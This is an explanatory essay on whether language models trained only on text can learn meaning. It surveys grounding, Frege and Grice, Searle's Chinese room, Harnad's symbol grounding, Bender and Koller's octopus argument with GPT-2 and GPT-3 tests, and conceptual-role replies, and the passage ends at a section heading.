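# Can language models trained on text learn meaning? Grounding, dialogue and the results of actions

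## How language models learn, and three meanings of "grounding"

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely one piece of text is to follow another. Such programs now answer questions, write software and hold long conversations. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the words they produce have any meaning beyond what human readers supply. Much of the present dispute goes back to *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), in which the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn meaning if it learns only from form, the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. The systems have changed a lot since then, and people use "meaning" and "grounding" for several different things, so this section explains how the models learn and defines these terms before the report turns to the arguments.

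### Predicting the next word

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives the example "the cat sat on the", where the word to predict is "mat". The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It uses the vectors so far to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable in that context and the others less probable. These adjustments are meant to reduce a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If "mat" had a probability of 0.25, the penalty is about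 1.39; at 0.5 it is about 0.69.

The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

To write, the model does the same calculation, picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

A lookup table could not do this job. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are about 10<sup>50</sup> possible sequences of ten words, and almost none of them occur in any library. The network has to generalize, partly by giving nearby vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Predicting text also involves other tasks, such as answering questions and translating, because the right continuation may be "Paris" after "what is the capital of France?" or "loutre de mer" after a request for the French for "sea otter".

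Still, the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" comes without a cat, a mat or the writer's purpose. The same six words can appear in a child's primer, a grammar exercise or a complaint about fur on the bathroom floor. The model's guesses also have no consequences outside its own parameters. If it gives a high probability to "sofa", nobody objects, no cat moves, and the next word in the training text is still "mat".

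### Three kinds of system

A text-only model is trained only through this exercise. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a text-only model, and Bender and Koller's argument is about such models.

Most people have only used models that went through post-training, a further stage after text prediction. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes its two usual parts. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example instructions paired with good answers. In preference tuning, people compare two answers and mark the better one. In the best-known version, a second model learns to predict those choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly, while staying fairly close to its earlier behavior. Developers can also reward results that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests.

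Whether post-training makes any difference to meaning is disputed. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who reward only factual accuracy. Training would then favor internal states that help the model get the facts right, which depends on how the world is and not just on patterns in the text. Schüle disagrees, arguing that post-training controls the output without much altering the underlying representation of language, and that early GPT models had similar semantic abilities without it. I think the two positions are partly compatible, because models with similar abilities can still differ in what their internal states are for.

 

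Other systems take in more than text, or can take actions. A vision-language model learns from images as well as text and encodes both as vectors in a single space. A model with tools can run code, open a web page or operate a computer, and the result becomes input for its next step.

The leading systems of 2026 belong to this last kind. OpenAI's summary of the training data for its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra lists text, images that contain text, and audiovisual content. OpenAI also reports that it shaped the model's behavior at every stage, from choosing that data to grading answers during reinforcement learning (training by reward). Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that reads detailed images and runs research loops in which it measures something, tries a change and checks the effect. Anthropic tested another of its 2026 models, Claude Opus 5, on images and on operating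 computers.

So evidence about one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. Bender and Koller's argument is about models trained only on text, and Claude Fable 5.2 also learned from images. If it describes a photograph correctly, that doesn't refute their argument, and even if they are right, Claude Fable 5.2 may still have learned meaning.

### Three things called grounding

Suppose someone at breakfast asks, "Can you pass me the red mug?"

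Referential grounding is whatever makes the words "the red mug" refer to one particular object, the mug by the sink. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that representations with this grounding "hook onto" the world, as the word "Paris" and a map of Paris both hook onto the city.

Sensorimotor grounding connects words to perception and bodily action, such as telling red from blue by looking or reaching for a handle. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) describes asking university students what "red" means. They say it is a color, or mention wavelengths and the cells of the eye, although children who know nothing about wavelengths can easily pick out red things. Kennington attributes this to people learning the word through experience with the things it describes.

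Conversational grounding is the work speakers do together to make sure they have understood each other. If a speaker mentions the red mug by the sink and there are two, the hearer may ask "The chipped one?" and the speaker may nod. The exchange adds to their common ground, which is what they assume they both know and accept.

One kind of grounding can be present without another. A person blind from birth can ask for the red mug, and so refer to it, without ever having seen red. Two people can each be satisfied that they have understood the other while thinking of different mugs.

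Coelho Mollo and Millière also count links from words to other words and from words to databases as grounding, but they hold that only referential grounding decides whether a model's words have meaning of their own. They argue by elimination. Sensorimotor grounding ties a word such as "mug" to a sensory image, but that image is itself a representation, and something still has to make it an image of a mug. Conversational grounding relies on speakers whose words and thoughts already have content. The argument is persuasive about reference, but it leaves open how much perception anyone needs to understand "red", and Coelho Mollo and Millière say that their claim does not extend to understanding.

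### Sense, reference and what a speaker means

Two expressions can refer to the same thing and still differ in meaning. The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the standard example in *On Sense and Reference* (1892). "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, but it took astronomy to establish that they are the same body, while anyone can know without astronomy that the morning star is the morning star. Frege concluded that an expression has a sense as well as a reference, and that the sense contains the way the expression presents its object. In his geometry example, three lines a, b and c cross at one point. "The intersection of a and b" and "the intersection of b and c" identify that point by different pairs of lines, so the statement that they coincide is informative.

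Text contains a lot of information about sense. Books describe the morning star as the bright one in the east before sunrise, and many add that it is also the evening star. One can therefore consistently hold that a text-only model learns a good deal about sense from these descriptions, but that they don't connect the words to Venus.

The British philosopher Paul Grice made a different distinction, between the standing meaning of an expression, which is the same across all its uses, and what a speaker means by it on one occasion. The standing meaning of "Can you pass me the red mug?" is a question about ability. The speaker at breakfast means it as a request, and a hearer who answers "Yes, I can" without passing the mug has misunderstood what the speaker meant.

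*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) argues that to mean something by an utterance is, roughly, to intend it to produce an effect in an audience *by means of* the audience's recognition of that intention. Intending to make someone believe something is not enough. A man who drops B's handkerchief at the scene of a murder wants the detective to suspect B, but he has not told the detective anything. Making the intention obvious is not enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognize that he wants this, but the head would convince her anyway. Grice also compares showing a husband a photograph of his wife with another man to drawing him a picture of the pair. The photograph would raise his suspicions even if he came across it by accident, whereas the drawing would do so only if he took it as an attempt to inform him and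 not as a doodle.

Grice was inclined to think that this occasional meaning is the basic kind, and that an expression's standing meaning is what people generally intend by it, though he called the point controversial. Next-word prediction supplies no intentions, so if Grice is right, a text-only model also lacks what it needs for standing meaning, unless it can recover people's purposes from what they wrote. Bender and Koller similarly define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intent, which is what a speaker is trying to convey or bring about.

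### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

Current arguments build on two that predate large language models. The American philosopher John Searle directed one of them at a Yale program that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, even though this was not stated in the story, and some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

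Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing that he cannot read. Rules in English tell him how to match the symbols by their shapes and which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he hands back answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program understands none either, since he is doing everything that it does. The argument covers rules that a network learned from text as well as rules that a programmer wrote, because Searle allows himself "any formal program you like".

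An obvious objection is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system (man, rulebook, scratch paper) understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Some defenders respond that a second subsystem inside the man understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle replies that the only reason to believe in this subsystem is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the question in dispute. He seems right that the burden of proof is on the defenders. But his own argument assumes that the man would notice any understanding in the system. Without that assumption, the man's failure to find understanding in himself does not show that the system has none.

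Another objection is that the computer could be put in a robot with a camera and motors. Searle thinks this adds nothing, because the camera's signals would reach the man as more Chinese symbols, and some of the symbols he hands out would move the robot's legs without his knowing it. Searle accepts that a machine could think, since he counts brains as machines, but he denies that running a program could ever be enough.

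In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad treats Searle's room as one example of a more general problem and adds another. He asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese using only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads to more entries, and the learner never finds out what any of them means. Harnad calls this difficult for an adult learning a second language. Codebreakers manage something like it, but they already have a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible for someone learning a *first* language, and a system with only symbols to work on is in the same position.

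Harnad also proposed a way to connect symbols to things, rather than only to other symbols. A system would need internal copies of the shapes that objects produce on its senses, and detectors for the features that distinguish horses, for example, from things that look like them. A neural network could learn those features from named examples. Once the system had connected "horse" and "stripes" to what it senses, it could learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognize a zebra the first time it saw one.

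Harnad's argument was about programs that manipulate discrete symbols by explicit rules, and he did not count neural networks among them. Coelho Mollo and Millière restate the problem for today's models. The vectors these models use for words are less arbitrary than symbols, since words used in similar ways get nearby vectors. But being near other vectors doesn't connect the vector for "horse" to actual horses any more than a dictionary entry connects the word to them.

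Searle and Harnad ask different questions that are easy to confuse. Searle grants the machine perfect behavior and still denies that it understands, so no test of its answers could change his mind. Harnad asks how symbols get their meaning, and he accepts a largely behavioral test of whether the system can tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He concedes that passing would not guarantee any inner experience of meaning. Adding a camera would make no difference to Searle's argument but is central to Harnad's solution, so the arrival of models that take images matters only for Harnad's question.

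Another objection to Harnad is that sensory images are just more representations. He answers that they are causally connected to objects. Light from the horse reaches the eye, and the eye's past exposure to horses shapes the detector. But if the causal connection provides the grounding, the senses may be only one way to get it. People who have seen horses wrote the text that models learn from, and it is an open question whether that longer causal chain is enough for grounding.

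### Where the views part

Bender and Koller's view has three main rivals. The first is that meaning lies largely in the relations between words, which are abundant in text. The second is that a model's words get their reference from the people who used them first. The third is that text is not enough, as Bender and Koller argue, and that the missing part comes from perception, action and interaction with other people.

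They disagree on four questions. How much of a speaker's meaning does the text determine, given that the same sentence can appear in both a primer and a complaint? Do models that learned from text represent the world it describes, or only patterns in its wording? When a person and a chatbot talk, do they reach a mutual understanding, or does the person do all the interpreting? And can a model predict an action's results if it learned mostly from people's accounts of what they did?

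## Bender and Koller's argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Bender and Koller wrote *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) after a long dispute on Twitter in 2018. By then researchers and journalists were describing language models as "understanding" what they read, and Bender and Koller thought the hype rested on a confusion. They had in mind GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and BERT, which Google had trained to fill in words missing from sentences. But their conclusion covers every learner trained only on form, however clever it is and however much text it gets.

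### Meaning as a relation

Let $E$ be the set of all expressions in a language and $I$ the set of all communicative intents. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between the two:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

$M$ is the set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which a speaker can use the expression $e$ to communicate the intent $i$. Understanding is the process of retrieving $i$ from $e$. The intents are about things outside language. These are often physical, such as a window that the speaker wants open, but they can also be abstract, such as the balance of a bank account, or imaginary.

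One expression usually belongs to many pairs. "Can you pass me the red mug?" is a request at breakfast, but a physiotherapist might say it to a patient with an injured wrist and really want to know. The hearer needs something besides the words to choose between the two intents. Standing meaning, which both uses share, has a relation of its own:

$$C \subseteq E \times S$$

$C$ pairs expressions with their standing meanings, the members of $S$. Linguists disagree about how to represent standing meanings, and Bender and Koller require only that a standing meaning have an interpretation, such as a way to check whether a sentence is true in a model of the world. A diagram of a sentence's structure doesn't qualify by itself, because a program could perhaps learn to draw such diagrams from form alone.

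On this account, a speaker starts with an intent and picks an expression whose standing meaning suits it in the circumstances. The hearer identifies the expression's standing meaning, then works out the intent by guessing at the speaker's state of mind. This second step can require a lot of inference. In an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", and the hearer has to work out that this means putting one hand inside the coat.

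With these definitions, the argument is short:

1. Meaning links expressions to something outside language, either to intents ($M$) or to standing meanings that have interpretations ($C$).
2. To understand an expression, a system needs a grasp of that link.
3. The training data of a text-only model contains expressions and no independent sign of the intents or objects that went with them.
4. No learner can work out a relation from data that show only one side of it.
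5. Therefore a text-only model cannot learn $M$ or $C$, and does not understand language.

Bender and Koller don't number their premises, and they put the fourth less bluntly, saying that the data lack sufficient signal. The argument still depends mainly on that premise. Someone who thinks meaning consists of relations between words will reject the first premise rather than the fourth. The third looks true by definition, but it is surprisingly hard to find a large body of text that contains no such signs.

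### The octopus test

The best-known part of the paper is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see either island, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A, pretending to be B. The question is whether A will notice.

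Whether O can pass for B depends on what A wants to talk about. A and B have spent many evenings on small talk, and Bender and Koller think that O could keep this up, because the messages serve mainly as company and a reply only has to fit with what came before. They concede that someone who learned only from patterns in text could be a decent conversation partner and could produce sentences that B never wrote.

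Next, A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went and how the design could be improved. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he couldn't build one even if he had the materials. Going only by how B answered similarly worded messages, perhaps about mangos and nails, he replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A may be happy with this reply, but Bender and Koller say that if she is, she has supplied all of its meaning herself. She assumes that anyone who writes English means to communicate something, and she knows what the words conventionally mean. Because she thinks O is B, she fills in the rest from what she knows about B.

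This point about the listener is independent of the main argument, and it holds up well. People attribute intentions to fluent text almost automatically. They did so even with ELIZA, a simple program from 1966 that largely turned the user's statements into questions. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a system has understood anything. It isn't evidence against understanding either, because A interprets messages in the same way when they really come from B.

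Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller say O fails here because answering requires him to match words to real things. They add that it also requires reasoning and creative problem solving. That makes the example harder to interpret. O might fail because he can't connect words to real things, or because the messages he read contained little about bears and sticks. Someone who had never seen a bear but had read a hundred books about them might give A good advice.

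The computer scientist Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, preserved part of the discussion that followed at the conference where the paper appeared. Many participants asked about O's chances. What if B had never heard of bears either? Aren't people sometimes vague and unhelpful too? Bender answered that the point wasn't really whether O could fool A, but what was missing from his input. (In a later version of the story, Bender replaced the octopus with a person in a library of Thai books.)

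Bender and Koller's argument differs from Searle's Chinese room. Searle allows the man in the room to give perfect answers, while Bender and Koller expect O to make a revealing mistake sooner or later because of how he learned. They do not rule out a machine that understands language, provided it learned from more than form.

### Java without outputs and photographs without captions

Bender and Koller also give two smaller thought experiments that don't rely on the bear example. In one, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. It sees only the code, with no compiler and no examples of what a program does with an input. It must then run a program and give the correct output.

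In the other, a model trains on English text and a very large collection of photographs, but nothing connects the texts to the pictures. In the test, the model looks at a photograph of dogs and answers questions such as "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" It is also told that Kim saw the picture and said, "What a cute dog!", and is asked what is cute. A correct answer to this second question is a region of the photograph.

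Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and unfair, and say this is their point. Someone who knows what Java means can execute it, and someone who knows English can answer questions about a picture, but neither kind of training data includes what the learner would need to do this.

Java is the cleaner case, because the meaning of a program is what it does when it runs and nobody has to guess at a speaker's mind. It is also where the argument ran into trouble. As colleagues pointed out to the authors before publication, the code on GitHub contains unit tests, which are short programs that check other programs. A programmer who has written a function to add numbers might include this line:

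`assertEquals(add(3, 5), 8)`

The line states that the function should return 8 when given 3 and 5. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from such lines. But they argue that the learner's developers would first have to equip it to identify and interpret unit tests, and that it would then have partial grounding in addition to form.

Michael doubts that the model needs any such help. Once it has read the line as far as the comma, it has to predict 8, and the reliable way to do that is to work out what `add` does with 3 and 5. Running the function is therefore part of predicting the next token, even if nobody marks the line as special. The code also contains subtler clues. Programmers number the items of a list and almost always ask for an item that exists, so the way they use those numbers carries some information about arithmetic.

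That seems right, and it makes the condition "only form" less clear than it looks, because a line of text can record what happened outside the text. But Michael also cautions that programmers choose which cases to test, and if their choices are systematically skewed, a model may be unable to separate their habits from the actual rules of Java. It might have to run some programs itself to tell the two apart. Researchers have since tried versions of both thought experiments, with real code and with unpaired images.

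Bender and Koller also dispute the common comparison with children, which assumes that children learn a language just by hearing it. They cite several studies against this assumption. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a word when the speaker was attending to the same object as they were, but not when the voice came from behind a screen. Bender and Koller conclude that we should not expect machines to learn meaning from form alone either. This conclusion is less certain than the findings, because the studies concern small children who heard a modest amount of speech, while a language model reads far more than any child hears and learns by a different method.

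### What the argument leaves out

Bender and Koller exclude several kinds of training data from their argument. They say a model can learn meaning from text combined with photographs or other perceptual data, to the extent that those data reflect what speakers wanted to convey. A model can also learn meaning from interaction, for example from dialogues with a record of whether the speakers succeeded or where they were looking.

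Bender and Koller also exempt some data that consist entirely of words from their argument. In one common exercise, people write pairs of sentences and label whether the first entails the second. The label is a word, but it states a semantic relation between the sentences, so Bender and Koller count it as more than form. They say the same of reading-comprehension questions with answers. They are less sure about "tl;dr", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", which is often written before a summary. If someone adds it to the end of an article, GPT-2 will try to summarize the article. One could argue that the model has learned to produce summaries without understanding anything, or that the person who typed "tl;dr" supplied information beyond form.

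These exemptions make the claim easier to defend, but also narrower than many readers have assumed. Web text contains many quizzes with answer keys, worked examples and summaries labelled as summaries. If a labelled pair of sentences goes beyond form when a researcher puts it in a data set, it is not obvious why the same pair should count as pure form on a web page.

Bender and Koller anticipate the reply that there is so much text in the world that it must be enough to teach meaning. They answer that the quantity doesn't matter, since O can listen for as long as he likes. They also think O couldn't learn to produce good replies forever without learning meaning. People constantly form new intents about a changing world, so he would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That would be decisive against a learner that only memorizes, but a neural network also generalizes,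 and they don't show that generalizing from form must eventually fail in the same way.

Unsupervised translation was a harder case for Bender and Koller. By 2018, researchers had built systems that learned to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller admit that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would *seem* to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest it might instead show, surprisingly, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

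That response is consistent, but anyone can give it about any task once a text-only model succeeds at it. Michael describes a symposium in 2015 where someone asked Leora Morgenstern what it would mean if a statistical system passed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which common sense decides what a pronoun refers to. Morgenstern, who had helped to propose the challenge, answered that it would then not be the test they had thought it was. This was a good prediction, because other researchers found flaws that made the sentences easier than intended, and by 2020 systems scored above 90 percent while still failing at related tasks. But Michael also warns that someone who gives this answer every time has stopped taking evidence into account.

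### GPT-2, the bear and "Three plus five equals"

Bender and Koller tried their questions on a real system in December 2019, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They gave it the start of a story in which a man called Robinson cries out that a bear is chasing him and that all he has is some sticks, and a survivalist begins to tell him what to do. They printed the first five continuations it generated.

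None of the replies would have helped. In one, Robinson was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. In another, he was to strap the sticks to his chest. A third turned into a news report about a grizzly that wildlife officers took to a medical center. When Bender and Koller replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to "just hug it and die".

Bender and Koller also had GPT-2 continue "Three plus five equals" five times. Four continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no answer. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any text-only model.

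GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It was trained in the same way as GPT-2 but on more text, and it had 175 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the version Bender and Koller had used. The writer Gwern Branwen gave it several of their prompts. According to Michael, GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some cajoling, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear.

So the prediction about arithmetic was wrong. It was about any text-only model, so it fails even if GPT-3 memorized "three plus five equals eight" from the many books that contain it. Memorization is also a poor explanation for GPT-3's success with many three-digit sums. The more basic mistake was to treat one model's failures as a sign of what its kind of training data lacks, when the model might have been too small.

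The bear example is less clear. Michael thinks Branwen partly made Bender and Koller's point for them, since Branwen had to write his prompts carefully to get anything useful. The advice also resembled what the US National Park Service publishes, which GPT-3 had almost certainly read, whereas the story was about B's ability to cope with something new. The prompt is also flawed because it omits the kind of bear. The usual advice is to play dead if a brown bear attacks and to fight back against a black bear, so no single answer is right.

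Michael also raises a problem with the original trials. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a character in a story on a web page may well get a sum wrong or give silly advice. GPT-2's continuation about "seven" reads like fan fiction, with two characters bantering. Similarly, when the linguist Allyson Ettinger asked BERT to complete "A robin is not a ___", its top guesses were "robin" and "bird". This may be a failure to grasp negation, but people also rarely write true and pointless sentences such as "a robin is not a shovel". Predicting what someone will write is a different task from saying what is true, and a model may do badly at the second because nobody has asked for it in a form that the model's training covers.

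Other tests of GPT-3 show how much the results depend on how the questions are asked and how the answers are marked. Marcus and Davis, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, report 157 trials from August 2020. Douglas Summers-Stay ran most of them for Marcus and Davis at two settings. At one, GPT-3 always gives the most probable continuation. The other, which he preferred for his own purposes, adds some randomness. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, a blog post, lists nine other prompts that GPT-2 had failed. GPT-3 got between five and seven of them right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. The post counts as correct a continuation in which somebody who grew up in Hamburg speaks fluent German but is not a native speaker.

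Current assistants answer both of Bender and Koller's prompts easily, but this is little evidence for or against their argument. These systems went through post-training, and many also learned from images, so they had more than form to learn from. The original GPT-3 is a much better test, but nobody controlled what its training text contained. A proper test would need a model trained only on text and a task whose solution does not appear in that text.

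The episode illustrates a problem that the computer scientist Samuel Bowman warned about in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). Bowman argued that researchers who want to counter hype often make false claims about what language systems cannot do, for instance by citing the failures of old models as if they applied to the latest ones. This damages their credibility when they warn about real harms, and leaves people less prepared for what stronger systems might do. Claims about what language models cannot do should therefore name the model and give a date.

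### A definition or a prediction

The GPT-3 results settled little, partly because the claim that text cannot teach meaning has two readings, and people on both sides switched between them.

Read as a definition, the argument is about what the word "meaning" applies to. Bender has called it a "category error" to credit a system that has only seen form with understanding meaning. If meaning is a link to something outside language, and a system has never had contact with anything outside language, no answer it gives can show that it has the link. GPT-3's arithmetic is then irrelevant, as is much other evidence, and a critic can fairly ask why anyone who builds or uses these systems should adopt the definition.

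The claim can be read as a prediction that a text-only system will always fail some test that people pass. When a participant at the 2020 conference summarized it in roughly these words, Koller agreed, and said that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" such a system. Bender and Koller also write in the paper that O's use of language will eventually diverge from that of someone who has real communicative intents. But as Michael observes, this is a very weak prediction, because whenever a system passes one test, there may always be another that it would fail. For example, readers could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones (they guessed correctly 52 percent of the time), but Bender could reply that people can do far more than write journalistic prose.

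Michael then disputes the premise that one cannot learn a relation from one side of it. Statisticians routinely estimate things they never observe. In a hidden Markov model, for example, a system passes through a series of unseen states, and each state makes some observable signals more likely than others. From a long record of the signals alone, a program can often work out how many states there are and how they follow one another, but it can't work out which real condition each state stands for. If the signals are the number of ice creams someone eats each day, the program may find two states that tend to persist, but someone still has to identify one of them as hot weather.

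To apply this idea to the octopus, suppose O has learned from the cable where every color word lies on three scales, from "light" to "dark", from "warm" to "cool", and from "saturated" to "washed out", but has no idea what these six words mean. He swims to the surface and asks A to show him. After a handful of examples, he can use "green" and "lavender" correctly, though nobody has shown him anything lavender. Michael can only accept that O learned what "lavender" means partly underwater and partly on land.

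Bender granted a version of this in the same discussion, saying that language has so much structure that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle get a long way. Bender did not want to suggest this would be easy or that such systems existed. If so, the disagreement is about how large the toehold has to be. Michael suspects it could be quite small, and that some of it might come from built-in assumptions of the kind every learning program has, such as an expectation that stories tell events in the order they happened.

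The analogy is limited because a program recovers hidden states only if it assumes the right kind of model from the start, which Michael calls a very strong assumption, and nobody knows whether human intentions can be recovered as easily as two kinds of weather. Still, the analogy seriously weakens the fourth premise, because a learner that sees only one side of a relation can learn much of how the other side is structured. The remaining claim is that the learner cannot tell from text alone what that structure is a structure of. Later authors have tried to make both claims precise.

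Michael is nevertheless closer to Bender and Koller than this suggests. A model that answers factual questions well may be storing facts, or it may be storing what encyclopedias usually report, what American schools teach, or what most people believe. These overlap heavily with the truth and with one another, but they sometimes differ, and next-word prediction does not favor the truth when they do. Someone outside the model has to decide that it should give true answers. Developers now use post-training to do this to some extent, so the point applies more to GPT-3 than to the assistants people use today.

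### The stochastic parrot

Most people know the argument through the phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), which is not in the 2020 paper. Bender introduced it a year later with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They wrote that a language model stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without any reference to meaning. Most of the 2021 paper is about other things. In lecture slides, Bender (2025) lists its topics as environmental and financial costs, data sets full of dominant viewpoints and worse, and the power of machine-made text to reproduce oppression and to mislead people. The last of these is linked to the octopus, because readers themselves supply the meaning they find in the text.

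The phrase "stochastic parrots" is catchier than the 2020 argument but suggests something slightly different. Parrots repeat what they hear, while the octopus in the argument produces new sentences and generalizes from one word to similar ones. If a model writes something nobody has written before, that is evidence against the parrot comparison but not against the 2020 argument.

Bender has since maintained the same position. In 2025 Bender told *Quanta Magazine* that the field's shift toward chatbots and other "synthetic text-extruding machines" was a dead end. The 2025 slides also quote a common retort, "how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?", and follow it with definitions of dehumanization. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the complaint about loose wording from "understanding" to the name of the whole field, arguing that people use it as if it referred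 to one coherent set of technologies. These arguments concern how people should talk about the systems and about one another, and they add no new evidence on what a model can learn from text.

Mitchell (2026), in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, says the phrase "stochastic parrot" was meant to name the error of concluding that language models are intelligent because they produce fluent language, which people associate with intelligence. A makes this error when she thanks O for his kind words about the catapult. The listener's habit of filling in meaning is enough to show that fluency is poor evidence of understanding. But the 2020 paper made the stronger claim that no text-only model could understand, which also needs the disputed fourth premise.

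## The view that meaning lies in the relations between words

Bender and Koller assume that meaning links expressions to something outside language. Berkeley psychologist Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, reject this premise in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that a concept gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. For example, part of the role of "dog" is that anyone who classifies something as a dog can infer that it is an animal (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026). People's writing is full of such inferences, so if meaning consists of them, a text-only model at least has the right material to learn from.

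In a 2022 survey cited by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-technology researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### The king of San Francisco

Many expressions have meaning without referring to anything. San Francisco has no king, but as Piantadosi and Hill point out, people can still work out that its king would live in the Presidio, a former army post overlooking the Golden Gate. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" has meaning although nobody could build one, and "justice" and "wit" don't pick out any object. A referent also isn't enough to determine a meaning. In Frege's example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning although both refer to Venus.

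Their best example is an ordinary concrete term, "postage stamp". Most people picture a small piece of gummed paper. But a country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or make them larger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Hardly anyone who knows the term has considered these cases, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that reference can't determine the concept. All of these stamps play the same role, in that someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with a card.

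They also borrow an example from the philosopher Ned Block. The formula *f* = *ma* doesn't exactly define force, mass or acceleration, but it relates the three to one another. Most people who use it can't say what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about mass are not meaningless.

"King of San Francisco" is intelligible to people who know of real kings and a real city, so examples like this show that one expression can have meaning without a referent, but not that a whole language could. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that a whole language could. They treat reference as one optional part of a conceptual role, and think reference matters for some words and not for others. That leaves open how much it matters for words like "coconut".

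*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises the related difficulty that the theory fits logical words best. Two rules give the meaning of "and": one may infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and either part from "A and B". A text-only model could conform to both rules, and there is arguably nothing else to know about "and", but nobody has a comparable set of rules for a word like "coconut".

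The relations that text shows most openly also differ from the ones the theory needs. "Hot" and "cold" appear in very similar sentences, so a model that learned only which words occur together would miss that a hot thing is not cold. Piantadosi and Hill reply that people's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a learner can work backwards from the writing to the concepts, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They consider whether predicting text teaches a model the relations the theory needs to be an empirical question. To answer it, researchers have to examine how the model's internal states relate to one another, because knowing its training data and design is not enough.

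### What a reader can learn about coconuts

A text-only model that has read a lot about coconuts can learn that they grow on palms near tropical coasts, that a fibrous husk surrounds a hard shell with white flesh and water inside, and that people open them with machetes. It can also combine these facts into conclusions that perhaps nobody has written down, such as that a coconut won't fit in an egg cup, that half a shell would hold soup, and that a catapult that throws limes will need a stronger arm to throw coconuts the same distance. The point about the catapult would have been a more useful reply to A than "Cool idea, great job!"

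One thing the links between words leave open is what coconuts are like to see, touch and taste. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares text to a codebook that gives the relations among its entries but not their content. The same paper mentions that people born blind agree with sighted people on most points about what animals look like, but differ on color. So language can convey more about appearance than one might expect. But blind people, unlike a text-only model, have handled hard, round and hairy things.

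The other is which things in the world are coconuts. A shopper who has never seen a coconut could find one on a market stall from the description "brown, hairy and nearly the size of a head". The description works because the shopper already knows which things are brown, which are hairy and which are heads. For the octopus, "brown" and "hairy" lead only to more words, as in Harnad's Chinese dictionary.

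### Two more islanders

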